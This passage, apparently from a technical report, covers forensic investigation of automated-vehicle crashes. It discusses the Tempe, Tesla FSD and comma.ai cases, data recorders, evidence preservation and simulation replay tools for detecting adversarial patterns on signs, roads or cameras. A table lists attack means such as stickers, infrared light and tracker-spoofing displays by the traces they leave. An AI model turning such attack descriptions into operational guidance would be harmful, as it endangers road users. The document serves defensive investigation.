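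The German offence of dangerous interference in road traffic requires proof that the interference actually endangered people or valuable property. Prosecutors would therefore need to show that a pattern on a sign had affected a car, or at least put someone in real danger. The British offence depends more on whether the danger was obvious, so a prosecution might be possible even without proof that the pattern fooled the car.

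### Tempe

The best-known investigation of a perception failure concerns a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. A Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test an automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. A safety driver was sitting behind the wheel. The SUV's stored data allowed the NTSB to reconstruct how the software had labelled Herzberg and where it had expected her to go. Its 2019 report gives this sequence:

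| Seconds before impact | Software's label | Software's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
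| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the SUV's path |

The software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact, but whenever her label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Although she was crossing steadily, it kept treating her as an object with no past movement. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary if it had no history, and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would probably follow its lane.

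The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it. Uber had also built in a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres, to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. The SUV began to slow down only 0.2 seconds before impact and was travelling at about 39 mph when it hit her. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking system for automated driving.

An attack could produce a similar log. A pattern that moved detection scores back and forth across a threshold might make labels change repeatedly, and ControlLoc, the attack on tracking, breaks the link between an object and its earlier record. In Tempe, though, the NTSB found an ordinary explanation in the software's design. The software could not label someone as a pedestrian unless that person was near a crosswalk. The labels also came mainly from lidar and radar, which a pattern printed to fool a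 camera would not directly affect.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing. The NTSB did not list an attack as a cause or contributing factor, and the software's design is enough to explain the changing labels.

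The criminal case took much longer and dealt with a narrower question. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within days of the crash. If investigators had suspected a third person of interfering with the SUV, the settlement and the criminal case would probably have been quite different, but explaining the software's behaviour would still have depended on the stored data.

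### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD in reduced visibility. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that opened this stage, records a death in one of the nine crashes. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

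Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and introduced software meant to detect when the cameras could not see well enough. NHTSA is examining whether this software fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver in time. A car could therefore miss a vehicle in fog without having the alleged defect, as long as it warned the driver early enough.

The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla submitted its report on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the visibility software the next day. It later told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. By that account, the update would apparently have made no difference in the other six. Tesla was judging its own product, and "affected" does not necessarily mean "prevented".

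NHTSA also reports that limitations in how Tesla stored and labelled its data prevented the company from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA therefore believes that Tesla may have reported too few of them. An attack that affected several cars in one place would be much harder to notice if some of the crashes were missing from the records.

In its July letter, NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions, such as "airborne obscurants or light sources", that the vehicle cannot clear and that prevent the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. This wording could include a laser or projector aimed at a camera, but NHTSA elsewhere in the letter describes relatively common environmental conditions, such as glare, fog and dust. An engineer answering the letter would therefore probably record an attack with light as glare, if the answer included the crash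 at all. The definition would not cover a printed pattern that hid a vehicle on a clear day.

NHTSA also asked Tesla which forms of "misuse or abuse" it had considered during development, but the question is about how the company encourages drivers to behave properly. Neither the opening document nor the letter mentions adversarial perturbations or deliberate interference with the cameras. This suggests that the investigation started from an ordinary explanation, which is reasonable because glare and fog are common. It doesn't show that NHTSA examined the nine crashes for an attack and found none.

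The investigation could still help if an attack is suspected in a later case. NHTSA asked Tesla for the distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. If a car failed to detect a vehicle well within the clear-conditions distance on a clear day, investigators would have a stronger reason to look for an unusual cause. Tesla's answer was due on August 12, 2026, though companies can ask to keep confidential business information out of the public version.

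### comma.ai

On September 21, 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of driver assistance devices that comma.ai sells for owners to install in existing cars. The devices run OpenPilot, the open-source system used in several of the attack studies. The investigation covers an estimated 30,000 devices and follows five crashes that killed three people and injured eleven others (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). In all five, the car ran into a stopped or slow vehicle in its own lane.

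NHTSA learned of the crashes from company reports, a consumer complaint and contact with police. It has confirmed that the system was on or engaged in several of them. Lambert quotes the agency as saying that the software "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". That description would fit a hiding attack or a false distance estimate as well as an ordinary failure.

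Known weaknesses in a driving system are a more ordinary explanation to check before an attack. Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026) reports that comma.ai warns on its website that stationary vehicles in the same lane can impair its adaptive cruise control. In one of the fatal crashes, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on. Two rear-seat passengers in the Toyota died. The known weakness makes an attack a less likely explanation, although it does not show why this particular car failed to stop.

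The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of the software modified by people outside the company. According to Infobae, NHTSA said other crashes may also have involved modified versions. The agency will have to establish which hardware and software each car was using. A replay on the official version could be misleading if the modification changed how the car detects other vehicles or brakes for them.

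When perception software is open source, an attacker can compute a pattern directly on the model, without a surrogate. An investigator can run the same software without asking the manufacturer for access, if the exact version is still available. If owners can modify the device, the first step after a crash should therefore be to preserve the installed software before an update or reset replaces it.

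In October 2016, NHTSA demanded information about comma.ai's first planned device and warned that it could prohibit the sale, and the company then abandoned the product (Fortune, 2016). Its founder, George Hotz, later released the software as open source. The present investigation is still at an early stage, and in stating its concern, NHTSA has neither raised the possibility of an attack nor ruled it out.

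### What the absence of an attributed attack means

None of the Tempe, BlueCruise, FSD or comma.ai investigations has so far attributed a crash to an adversarial perturbation. Excluding six further Tesla incidents, they cover 17 crashes, which is too few to rule out such attacks. Suppose, implausibly, that attacks caused one in fifty crashes of this kind. Even if investigators recognized every attack, the chance of finding none among 17 crashes would be $0.98^{17}$, or about 71%. If they recognized only one attack in five, it would be about 93%.

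The share of crashes caused by attacks is probably far below one in fifty, given how rarely the published attack patterns worked on production cars. Crash investigations would be better evidence of this if investigators routinely recorded whether they had checked the scene and the video for altered objects, even when they found none.

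## The evidence in the vehicle and at the scene

Some evidence of an attack lasts only moments. An attacker can switch off a projector within a second of the crash, and the car may delete its recordings within minutes. A shop's security camera may record over the relevant hour within days or weeks. A sticker might stay on a sign for years, but the road authority could also replace the sign the next morning. An investigator therefore has to collect the shortest-lived evidence first, usually before anyone has suggested an attack.

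### What disappears from the scene first

An attack that uses light leaves no physical trace, so the first officers at the scene should ask witnesses about unusual lights or displays and note any equipment within sight of the car's camera. They should also record the registration numbers of other vehicles, in case one of them carried the attack pattern.

Investigators next collect video from dashcams, phones, doorbells and shops. They need the original files, because messaging apps usually compress video. They should also check each camera's clock against the correct time, since an error of a minute can make it impossible to match a flash of light with the car's log. Security cameras that record in infrared at night are particularly useful, because they may have captured a reflection that no witness could see.

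Investigators can calculate the sun's position later from the time and place, but they need an accurate time because the sun moves about 15 degrees across the sky every hour. They need photographs of the sky and road surface to record clouds, spray and wet patches, because these can't be calculated and the nearest weather station may be kilometres away. The sun will be in almost the same place at the same time the next day, so if the weather is similar, investigators can photograph the approach again in nearly the original light.

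The search for altered objects should cover everything in the camera's view and extend well back along the car's route. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres in five seconds, and a car with spatial memorization may still be displaying a false sign that it detected earlier.

Nobody should clean the part of the crashed car's windscreen in front of the camera until someone has photographed it from both sides, with a bright light shining through it. Investigators should then keep the windscreen, because a repair shop or salvage yard will otherwise throw it away.

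### Photographs from the height of the car's camera

The viewpoint of a photograph can greatly change how a mark on the road looks. From a camera mounted 1.3 metres above the ground, a 3-metre-long mark that starts 20 metres ahead appears only about half a degree tall. To a person standing a metre away from it, the same mark appears more than 35 degrees tall. Raising the camera to an adult's eye level of 1.7 metres, without moving it closer, makes the mark appear about 30% taller.

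Viewing position also matters for upright objects. A poster on a wall may appear right beside a stop sign when seen from the car's lane, but far from the sign when seen from the pavement. A reflection on a sign may be visible from one lane but not from the next.

Investigators should measure the camera's height and sideways position on the car, or on another car of the same model. They should then take photographs from that position at regular intervals along the approach, starting before the point where the system would normally detect the object. A single photograph could easily miss the distances at which a pattern works. An ordinary camera also differs from the car's camera in lens, exposure and colour response, so it is worth driving a car of the same model along the route and recording through its own camera.

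### Why the object itself should be kept

Photographs preserve only the views that someone thought to take. A laboratory that has the object itself can photograph it from other distances, in other light and with the right type of camera. It can also measure how the surface reflects infrared light, which an ordinary photograph doesn't record.

The back of a sticker may matter as much as the front, because fingerprints, adhesive and traces of the printing process could help show who put it there. Investigators should measure the sign's height and angle, then remove and keep the whole sign rather than peel the sticker off, since the sticker's exact position can affect whether the pattern works. A replacement sign has to go up at the junction immediately.

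A pattern on the road is harder to preserve. Investigators can photograph it, scan the surface in 3D and sample the material, ideally before it rains or traffic resumes.

### What an event data recorder holds

An event data recorder stores information such as speed, braking and throttle position. It continuously overwrites a temporary buffer and saves the contents only if a crash exceeds a set threshold or triggers a device such as an airbag. The current US rules, in NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), do not require cars to have a recorder, but a road safety group told the agency that more than 99% of vehicles are estimated to have one.

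The rules originally required five seconds of data before the crash, with two readings per second, so a car at 50 km/h would travel about 7 metres between readings. According to NHTSA, five seconds was often too short to capture critical manoeuvres at intersections or before a car left the road. A December 2024 rule therefore raises the requirement to 20 seconds, with ten readings per second.

Manufacturers said the change would require more memory, and more backup power to save the recorder's buffer if the crash cuts the electricity. In May 2026, NHTSA gave them more time. The new requirement will apply to a quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles from September 2028 and to all of them from September 2031, so investigators will be working with five-second records for many years.

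Even the longer record will contain no images, because the US definition of event data excludes audio and video. The recorder can show that a car approached a stop sign at a steady 50 km/h and that nobody pressed the brake. A sticker, sun glare or a system that was never designed to respond to stop signs could produce the same record. There may be no record if a car stops suddenly for a false sign and the car behind hits it only lightly.

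### Data storage rules for automated driving

Vehicles with automated driving systems may also have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). NHTSA describes its contents as timestamped flags that show whether a human or the machine was driving.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a system that records, for example, when the automated system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version installed at the time. China has a mandatory standard for recording automated driving data, GB 44497-2024, which took effect in January 2026.

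The United States has not adopted an equivalent requirement. In its May 2026 rule, NHTSA declined to adopt a standard for these systems from the engineering association IEEE because it was outside the rule's scope. The agency was taking part in UN work on a global regulation that may cover them. Two cars of the same model could therefore hold different records if the manufacturer built them for different markets.

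Such flags help establish who was driving and, under the UN rule, which software was running. An emergency manoeuvre on an empty road would also be a useful clue to an appearing attack. But the flags do not show what was in the camera's view, so investigators depend on the manufacturer's recordings for that.

### What manufacturers' logs can add

The most useful recording would contain the camera images, every detection with its confidence score, the tracked objects and the planned path. The scores matter because a list of accepted detections doesn't show whether the network missed a sign completely or scored it just below the threshold.

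Some proposed logs would leave out most of this evidence. *AVGuard*, Hoque and Hasan's design for recording evidence in automated vehicles, lists the contents of a perception entry: cars, pedestrians, traffic lights, road signs, undefined objects and the confidence of the lane detection. Such an entry could show that a stop sign was missing from the software's output, but not why, because it includes no image or score for the sign.

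Storing all the data an automated vehicle produces is impractical. Hoque and Hasan estimate that the vehicle produces about 4,000 gigabytes a day and that its cameras produce 20 to 40 megabytes per second. But at that rate, 30 seconds of camera data takes up only 0.6 to 1.2 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary memory card. Whether the camera data from just before a crash is kept therefore depends mostly on how the vehicle is designed.

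Even complete recordings may be unreadable without the manufacturer's help. In a separate investigation of Tesla, NHTSA extended the company's deadline to March 9, 2026, for submitting video, event data recorder files and records of messages between the car's components. Tesla had said it first needed to convert the files into a readable format.

### How stored data loses detail

Recording at a low frame rate can miss a short attack entirely. ControlLoc, the attack on tracking, needed 2.8 frames on average, or about 0.14 seconds at 20 frames per second. A car that saves one frame per second has only about a 14% chance of recording any part of such an attack. Hoque and Hasan suggest logging a selection of frames because neighbouring frames contain similar information, which is usually true but not during an attack designed to change the image for only a few frames.

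Video compression discards fine detail and stores much of each frame as a difference from the one before. The perception network normally receives the image before compression, so a pattern that caused a perception error may look harmless in the stored clip, and replaying the clip may not reproduce the error. Investigators should ask for the least compressed copy that exists and should never rely on a recording of a screen.

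If a car still runs after a minor crash, driving it may overwrite its data. A software update can destroy more evidence, because it may delete logs and replace the model that made the error. A version number alone may not be enough to restore that model. Investigators need the network's learned weights, the detection thresholds, the camera processing, the configuration and the camera's calibration, preferably with a computer of the same type to run them on. If the detection score for a sign was close to the threshold, a small difference in any of these could change the result.

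Aerospace companies have faced this problem for longer. Semiconductor Engineering's *Anatomy Of An Autonomous Vehicle Crash* quotes Louie de Luna of Aldec, an engineering software company, as saying that the most successful ones archive the exact versions of their hardware, operating systems and tools so they can repeat a test after a crash, even if the technology is ten years old and no longer in use. He compares the expense to insurance.

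Outsiders may not learn which hardware and software versions a car had. In April 2026, a federal judge found that Tesla's version data and crash narratives qualified as confidential in a public records case brought by the Washington Post, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The ruling concerns public disclosure, so NHTSA still has the data, but independent researchers may be unable to check conclusions that depend on it.

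### Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how hard it can be to get crash data from a manufacturer, though the case involved driver assistance and a distracted driver rather than an attack. On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

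The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes what normally happens to the data. After a crash, the car's computer gathers it into a package called a snapshot, compresses it and transmits it to Tesla. Tesla's system unpacks the files, distributes them across its servers and indexes them by the car's computer and by trip. Tesla can use the files to make a video annotated with what the software detected and planned.

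Electrek (2025), drawing on the trial transcript, reports that McGee's car sent its snapshot within about three minutes. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui, Washington Post) reports that the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice for Teslas.

About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted. The technician later said he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it. Tesla acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data at the time of the inspection. Thadani and Siddiqui quote Alan Moore, a forensic engineer for the plaintiffs, as saying that switching the computer on starts automatic processes, which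 can include a software update, on the storage that holds the evidence.

The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla said it had found video from the forward-facing cameras and diagnostic logs but no snapshot under either index entry, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the Highway Patrol. That October, five and a half years after the crash, a hacker working with them examined a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's storage and found the snapshot and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

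Tesla accepted that it had held the data all along. In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that the company had negligently failed to find it, but she was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs for recovering and testing the data. Thadani and Siddiqui also report that a software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that the relevant data was neither deleted nor corrupted.

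In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, which left it liable for $243 million. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs were defending the verdict before an appeals court that September.

The recovered data included annotated video showing what the software had detected, which an event data recorder could not show. The software detected a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. At 62 mph, that is 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before reaching them. If anyone had suspected that a pattern hid the SUV completely, these detections would have been strong evidence against it.

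They would not have ruled out a pattern that only delayed detection. The plaintiffs argued that other log data would show the car's radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet away. If the figures are comparable, an investigator would want to know why the annotated video showed a detection so much later. The delay may well have an ordinary explanation, since cameras and radar have different ranges and the software may not treat every radar echo as an obstacle.

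The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from the video about who was to blame. Tesla said it proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs said it showed that the car had failed to warn the driver. Even good data on what the software detected may not settle such a dispute.

In a suspected attack, the manufacturer would have a stake in the findings, because an attacker could take some of the blame. Investigators should therefore secure an independent copy of the data before anyone knows what it shows. That may be getting harder, as the hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had tightened access so much that he could not extract the data after a similar crash today. An early written demand to the manufacturer should cover the data on its servers, the index entries, any deletion records and the exact software version.

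### Hashes and chain of custody

A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. A common method, SHA-256, produces 256 bits however large the file is. Changing a single pixel in a video file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to alter a file while keeping its hash the same. If the police, the manufacturer and the victims' expert all receive the hash on the day someone copies the data, any of them can later check that the file in court is identical to that copy.

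The hash does not prove that the file was genuine at the start. Someone could alter a log first and calculate the hash afterward. Hoque and Hasan treat the manufacturer, the owner and the investigator as people who might do this, so AVGuard calculates hashes while the vehicle is driving. Each one covers the new log entry and the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is the encrypted log entry, $H$ is the hash function and $h_{i-1}$ is the hash from the previous step. If someone alters the fortieth entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. The manufacturer also signs each entry digitally. At the end of each day, the system publishes the resulting proofs online so nobody can secretly rebuild the whole chain later.

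A hash chain is vulnerable until its latest hash is published. If a car crashes at noon, somebody who controls the system might have until the evening to rewrite the chain, and a badly damaged car might publish nothing. Sending the latest hash to an independent party immediately after a crash would reduce this risk. A hash chain also protects only what the software recorded, so if a pattern fools the camera, the log will contain the false detection even if nobody has tampered with it.

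The chain of custody is the written record of who held each piece of evidence, when, and what they did with it. It should cover the sticker and the windscreen as well as the files. For a car's computer, the safest procedure is to leave it switched off and disconnected from any network, copy its storage with equipment that cannot write to it, and calculate the hash of the copy. Investigators can then seal the original and work only on the copy. The service centre visit in the Benavides case did not follow this procedure, but the Highway Patrol kept the computers for years, so there was still data to copy.

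### Which records could reveal each attack

The event data recorder is among the records most likely to survive a crash, but it reveals the least about an attack.

| Means of attack | Record that could show it | Record that could not |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker or poster on or near a sign | The object itself; original video of the approach | Event data recorder; a list of accepted detections without images |
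| Pattern on the road surface | Photographs from camera height before the mark wears away; video with the detected lane | Event data recorder, even if it shows the car's movement |
| Pattern on another vehicle | Video from the crashed car or others nearby; the other vehicle, if police can trace it | Photographs of the scene after that vehicle has left |
| Display that misleads the tracker (ControlLoc) | Video at the full frame rate, with the tracker's log | Video saved at one frame per second |
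| Display that steers a vehicle along a route (JackZebra) | Video of the whole journey | A recording of only the last 20 seconds |
| Patch triggered by sound or laser | Car video showing the distortion or stripe | Photographs of the patch taken afterward |
| Visible light alone | Car or bystander video from the moment of the attack | A search of the scene the next day |
| Infrared light | Images from the car's camera, if it responds to infrared | Witness accounts; video from a camera with an infrared filter |
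| Scratch, sticker, extra lens or tape on the camera | The uncleaned windscreen or sensor; clips from earlier drives | A search of the roadside; video from other cars |
| Written words | The sign; video of it; the model's stored answers | A list of detected objects, which may be entirely correct |

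## Replaying the crash and changing one factor at a time

To test whether an altered object affected the car, investigators can replay the crash by running the recorded or reconstructed events through the driving software, then replay it with one factor changed. This is called a counterfactual test. If the software misses a stop sign with a sticker on it but detects the same sign without the sticker, the sticker probably made the difference.

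### Three kinds of replay

The quickest kind of replay feeds the recorded camera images to the same version of the software. If the software misses the sign again, investigators have reproduced the perception error and can follow the detection score from frame to frame. They can also edit the images, for instance by painting over the sticker in the sign's colours, and check whether the software now detects the sign. Because editing can itself change what the software detects, they should make a similar edit elsewhere on the sign for comparison.

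This replay can't show how the car would have moved if the software had responded differently. If the software detects the sign in the edited images and commands braking, the next recorded image still comes from a car that didn't brake. The replay therefore shows that braking would have started, but not whether the car would have stopped in time.

Playing back recorded data also doesn't always give the same result. Sakib, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied playback in the Robot Operating System, which many research vehicles use to pass messages between programs. Messages can arrive late or go missing during playback, so an error from the original drive may not reappear. Investigators should therefore play the unedited recording several times and compare the results with the car's log before changing anything.

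The second kind of replay is a reconstruction in a simulator. The driving software controls a simulated car, so a decision to brake changes what happens next. Investigators can also change almost any factor, including the weather and the speed of other vehicles.

A simulator generates its own camera images, which don't reproduce the fine detail that a perturbation may depend on, such as the exact printed colours or the sensor's noise. For example, the car camouflage that Di and colleagues tested worked far better in digital images than on a real car. Whether or not a simulated sticker causes a perception error, the result is therefore weak evidence about the real sticker. Simulators are better for showing what a car does after a perception error that investigators have already established.

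In the third kind, investigators drive a car of the same model, with the same software, past the preserved object at the scene. This is the best test of whether the pattern fools the car, because the object, the lens and the daylight are all real. *RVPLAYER* (Choi, Cheng and Zhang, 2022), a study of how to trace attacks on robotic vehicles, calls field tests ideal but extremely expensive and often infeasible, because the physical conditions are hard to recreate. Investigators also have to stop the test before the car crashes.

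Investigators can use the drives to measure how often the car misses the sign and from what distance, then build those misses into a simulation to see whether they lead to a crash. Ma and colleagues tested ControlLoc in a similar way.

### How ROCAS searches for a cause

Feng and colleagues' method, ROCAS, automates replay in simulation. It first rebuilds the last 30 seconds before the accident from the car's records, which average about 30 megabytes. The records contain the car's position and the boxes its software placed around other road users. ROCAS converts the positions to the simulator's coordinates and checks that the accident happens again. It counts both collisions and sudden emergency stops as accidents.

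This first step would go wrong after an attack, because the reconstruction relies on what the car detected. If a pattern hid a parked van, the van would be missing from the records and from the simulation. If an appearing attack made the car detect a false vehicle, the simulation would include it as a real one. Investigators would have to correct the scene using photographs and measurements before they could trust the replay.

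In the second step, ROCAS keeps the driving software the same and changes the surroundings. It can move or turn other vehicles, change their speed or colour, remove buildings and plants, switch traffic lights and alter the weather. It searches for the smallest change that prevents the accident, giving priority to objects close to the car and in front of it.

Whatever ROCAS has to change is the triggering entity. Feng and colleagues define triggering entities as the set of objects whose minimal change meets two conditions. The first is that the accident no longer happens:

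$$E(C,\; M \oplus \Delta M,\; A \oplus \Delta A) \rightarrow \text{no accident}$$

Here $E$ is a run of the simulation and $C$ stands for the software's settings, which stay the same. $M$ is the state of fixed objects and the weather, $A$ is the state of everything that moves, and $\Delta M$ and $\Delta A$ are the changes. The second condition is that the changed run closely resembles the original one until shortly before the accident:

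$$\sum_{t \in [0,\, d-\delta]} \lVert A(t) - A'(t) \rVert < \epsilon$$

$A(t)$ describes the moving objects at time $t$ in the original run and $A'(t)$ describes them in the changed run. The accident happens at time $d$, $\delta$ is a short period before it, and $\epsilon$ is the largest total difference allowed. Without this condition, ROCAS could trivially prevent any accident by stopping all the traffic.

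In the roundabout case, the triggering entity was the red truck, because removing it was enough to prevent LAV's sudden stop.

ROCAS now has two very similar runs, one with the accident and one without. In the third step, it compares the messages that the software's modules sent each other in the two runs. It scores the difference between each pair of messages from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). There is always some difference, so ROCAS looks for the moment when the score on each message channel jumps, and then works backwards from the controls.

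In one accident, for example, Apollo treated a slowly moving car as stationary and hit it. The prediction messages of the two runs diverged at 4.5 seconds, the planning messages at 7.0 seconds and the control messages at 7.1 seconds, when the accident happened. The perception messages showed no jump, so ROCAS traced the fault to the prediction module. It ignored a jump at 1.5 seconds in the messages about the vehicle's own state because that jump came more than three seconds before the control messages diverged.

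The fourth step restores the original scene and searches that module's settings for the smallest change that prevents the accident. Again, the car's behaviour must stay almost the same until shortly before the accident. In the Apollo example, the other car was moving at 0.98 metres per second, and Apollo treated any object slower than 0.99 as stationary. Lowering that threshold to 0.5 prevented the collision, as did speeding the other car up to 1.2 metres per second.

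For the red truck, the setting responsible was LAV's braking threshold of 0.1. Raising it to 0.5 prevented the stop, while raising the maximum speed from 35 to 50 km/h made no difference. The detailed results list the new threshold as 0.2 instead of 0.5, which seems borderline because the truck's braking score hovered around 0.2.

Comparing the messages matters because there are many settings to search. It reduced the search by about 86% on average, and without it the search found nothing within 12 hours.

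Feng and colleagues started with 184 simulated accidents from earlier studies. They kept the 144 that ended in a collision or an emergency stop and that someone could cause by changing the surroundings, and sorted them into 12 types. ROCAS identified a triggering entity for all 12 types and a responsible setting for 10. The study doesn't report accuracy for individual cases. The 10 types with an identified setting contain 137 of the 144 cases, so the accuracy for settings would be 95% if ROCAS was right about every case in those types.

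In the other two types, no setting could have helped because the software lacked a necessary function. Apollo, for example, had no way to avoid a vehicle approaching from the side or from behind.

None of the 12 types involves an adversarial perturbation, and the surroundings that ROCAS can change don't include traffic signs or printed patterns. Someone would have to add these before using it on a suspected attack. In an end-to-end system, which has no separate modules, ROCAS can find the triggering entity but not the module or setting responsible.

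Changing a setting can prevent a crash even if that setting wasn't the original mistake. In one case, a truck skidded at an angle on a wet road and Apollo drove into it. ROCAS found that increasing a safety margin from 0.1 to 1 prevented the collision. Feng and colleagues then read the code and found that the actual mistake was that it treated the truck as facing the direction it was moving. Similarly, a lower detection threshold might have let a car detect a stop sign despite a sticker. That would show the manufacturer could have made the car more resistant to the sticker, but the sticker could still be a cause of the crash.

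### Correcting one module at a time

Investigators can also find a fault by correcting the output of one software module before it reaches the next. *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called IRCA that does this for cars that combine camera and lidar. IRCA replaces a suspect module's output with the correct one, which a simulator can supply, and runs the system again. If a pedestrian the system had missed now appears in the final list of objects, that module contributed to the failure. To save time, IRCA first tests whole branches of modules at the points where they merge, then repeatedly halves the chain of modules that remains.

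The main test used faults that developers had reported in Autoware, an open-source driving system. IRCA reached an average F1 score of 95.39%, which combines precision (the share of flagged modules that were at fault) and recall (the share of faulty modules that IRCA flagged). The figure is somewhat generous because a failure often had several valid explanations, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared each answer with the closest one. For the arrangement that combined camera and lidar, the score was 97% against the closest explanation and 65% when averaged over all the valid ones. On faults that the researchers inserted, the score was 97% with a single fault and 89% with several.

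They also tried IRCA on a real car that had missed a pedestrian standing close to a parked car about 13 metres ahead. IRCA traced the error to the module that groups lidar points into objects, which had evidently merged the two. When that module's output was corrected, the system detected the pedestrian. For a suspected attack on a camera, investigators would want to check whether correcting the camera detector alone also removes the error. If it does, the error arose in the part of the system that a printed pattern can affect, though glare could cause the same error.

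In one test on Apollo, the camera captured two pedestrians, but the system didn't report them. Correcting the camera detector made no difference, because the module that merges the sensors also discarded them. Similarly, removing a sticker might not prevent a crash even if the sticker did fool the camera, because a second fault could cause the same crash. Investigators should therefore compare the detector's output across replays, as well as the car's behaviour.

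Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to complete driving systems in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*. As an example, they ask what would have happened in the Tempe crash if Uber's software had not misclassified Elaine Herzberg, but they didn't replay that crash. Their tool identified the faulty component for all eight real Apollo bugs they tried, but only one of those bugs was in perception. The tool also assumes that a single component is at fault.

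For perception errors, the tool finds the last moment at which correcting the output would still have prevented the accident. It first corrects the output from halfway through the run onwards. If this prevents the accident, it tries a later starting point, and otherwise an earlier one. In a suspected attack, this would show how long the pattern must have kept causing errors for the crash to happen.

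### ACAV and RVPlayer

Some analysis is possible without running the software again. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that uses only recorded messages. It discards the parts of a recording unrelated to the accident, then compares the car's plan at each remaining moment with where the other vehicles went. If the software predicted that a van would stay in its lane but the van crossed the car's path, ACAV records a wrong prediction.

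ACAV found causal events in 103 of 110 simulated Apollo accidents. In a second test, on 1,206 accidents with inserted faults, its accuracy was 96.44% for prediction faults and 85.73% for planning faults. But none of its five types of causal event is a perception error. If an adversarial pattern hid a vehicle from the perception system for the whole approach, the recording would presumably contain no track of that vehicle to compare with the plan, and ACAV might miss the cause or attribute the crash to another module.

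ACAV reported loss of control, such as skidding, in all 103 accidents because they all happened in rain or snow. Loss of control is one of the five types. A log can show that a car skidded just before a collision, but investigators would have to replay the accident on a dry road to find out whether the skid contributed to the collision.

Choi and colleagues built RVPlayer, which replays an accident in a simulator and lets the investigator change a setting, the code or the state of the vehicle. They tested it on six robotic vehicles, four of them real, as well as on recordings of five real automated drives and 1,194 instances of attacks from the literature. They report that it identified the causes of the attacks without false positives. Its logging added only 6.57% as much overhead as a simple logging design, so the logging could probably run all the time in a vehicle.

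Feng and colleagues doubt that RVPlayer would work well for cars. It records outside disturbances, such as gusts of wind, and reapplies them during the replay. That suits a drone, but a car responds to other road users, whose influence is much harder to isolate and reapply.

The success rates of these methods aren't comparable, because each study used different accidents and a different definition of success. ROCAS and IRCA offer the more useful procedures for investigating a suspected adversarial pattern, but their published tests involve ordinary faults. Investigators still have to test the pattern itself to get evidence that it fooled a particular car.

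### A removal test for a suspected pattern

Suppose a car drove past a stop sign with an odd sticker on it at 50 km/h in low sun. Investigators have kept the sign and obtained a car of the same model with the same software. They close the road and put a trained driver behind the wheel.

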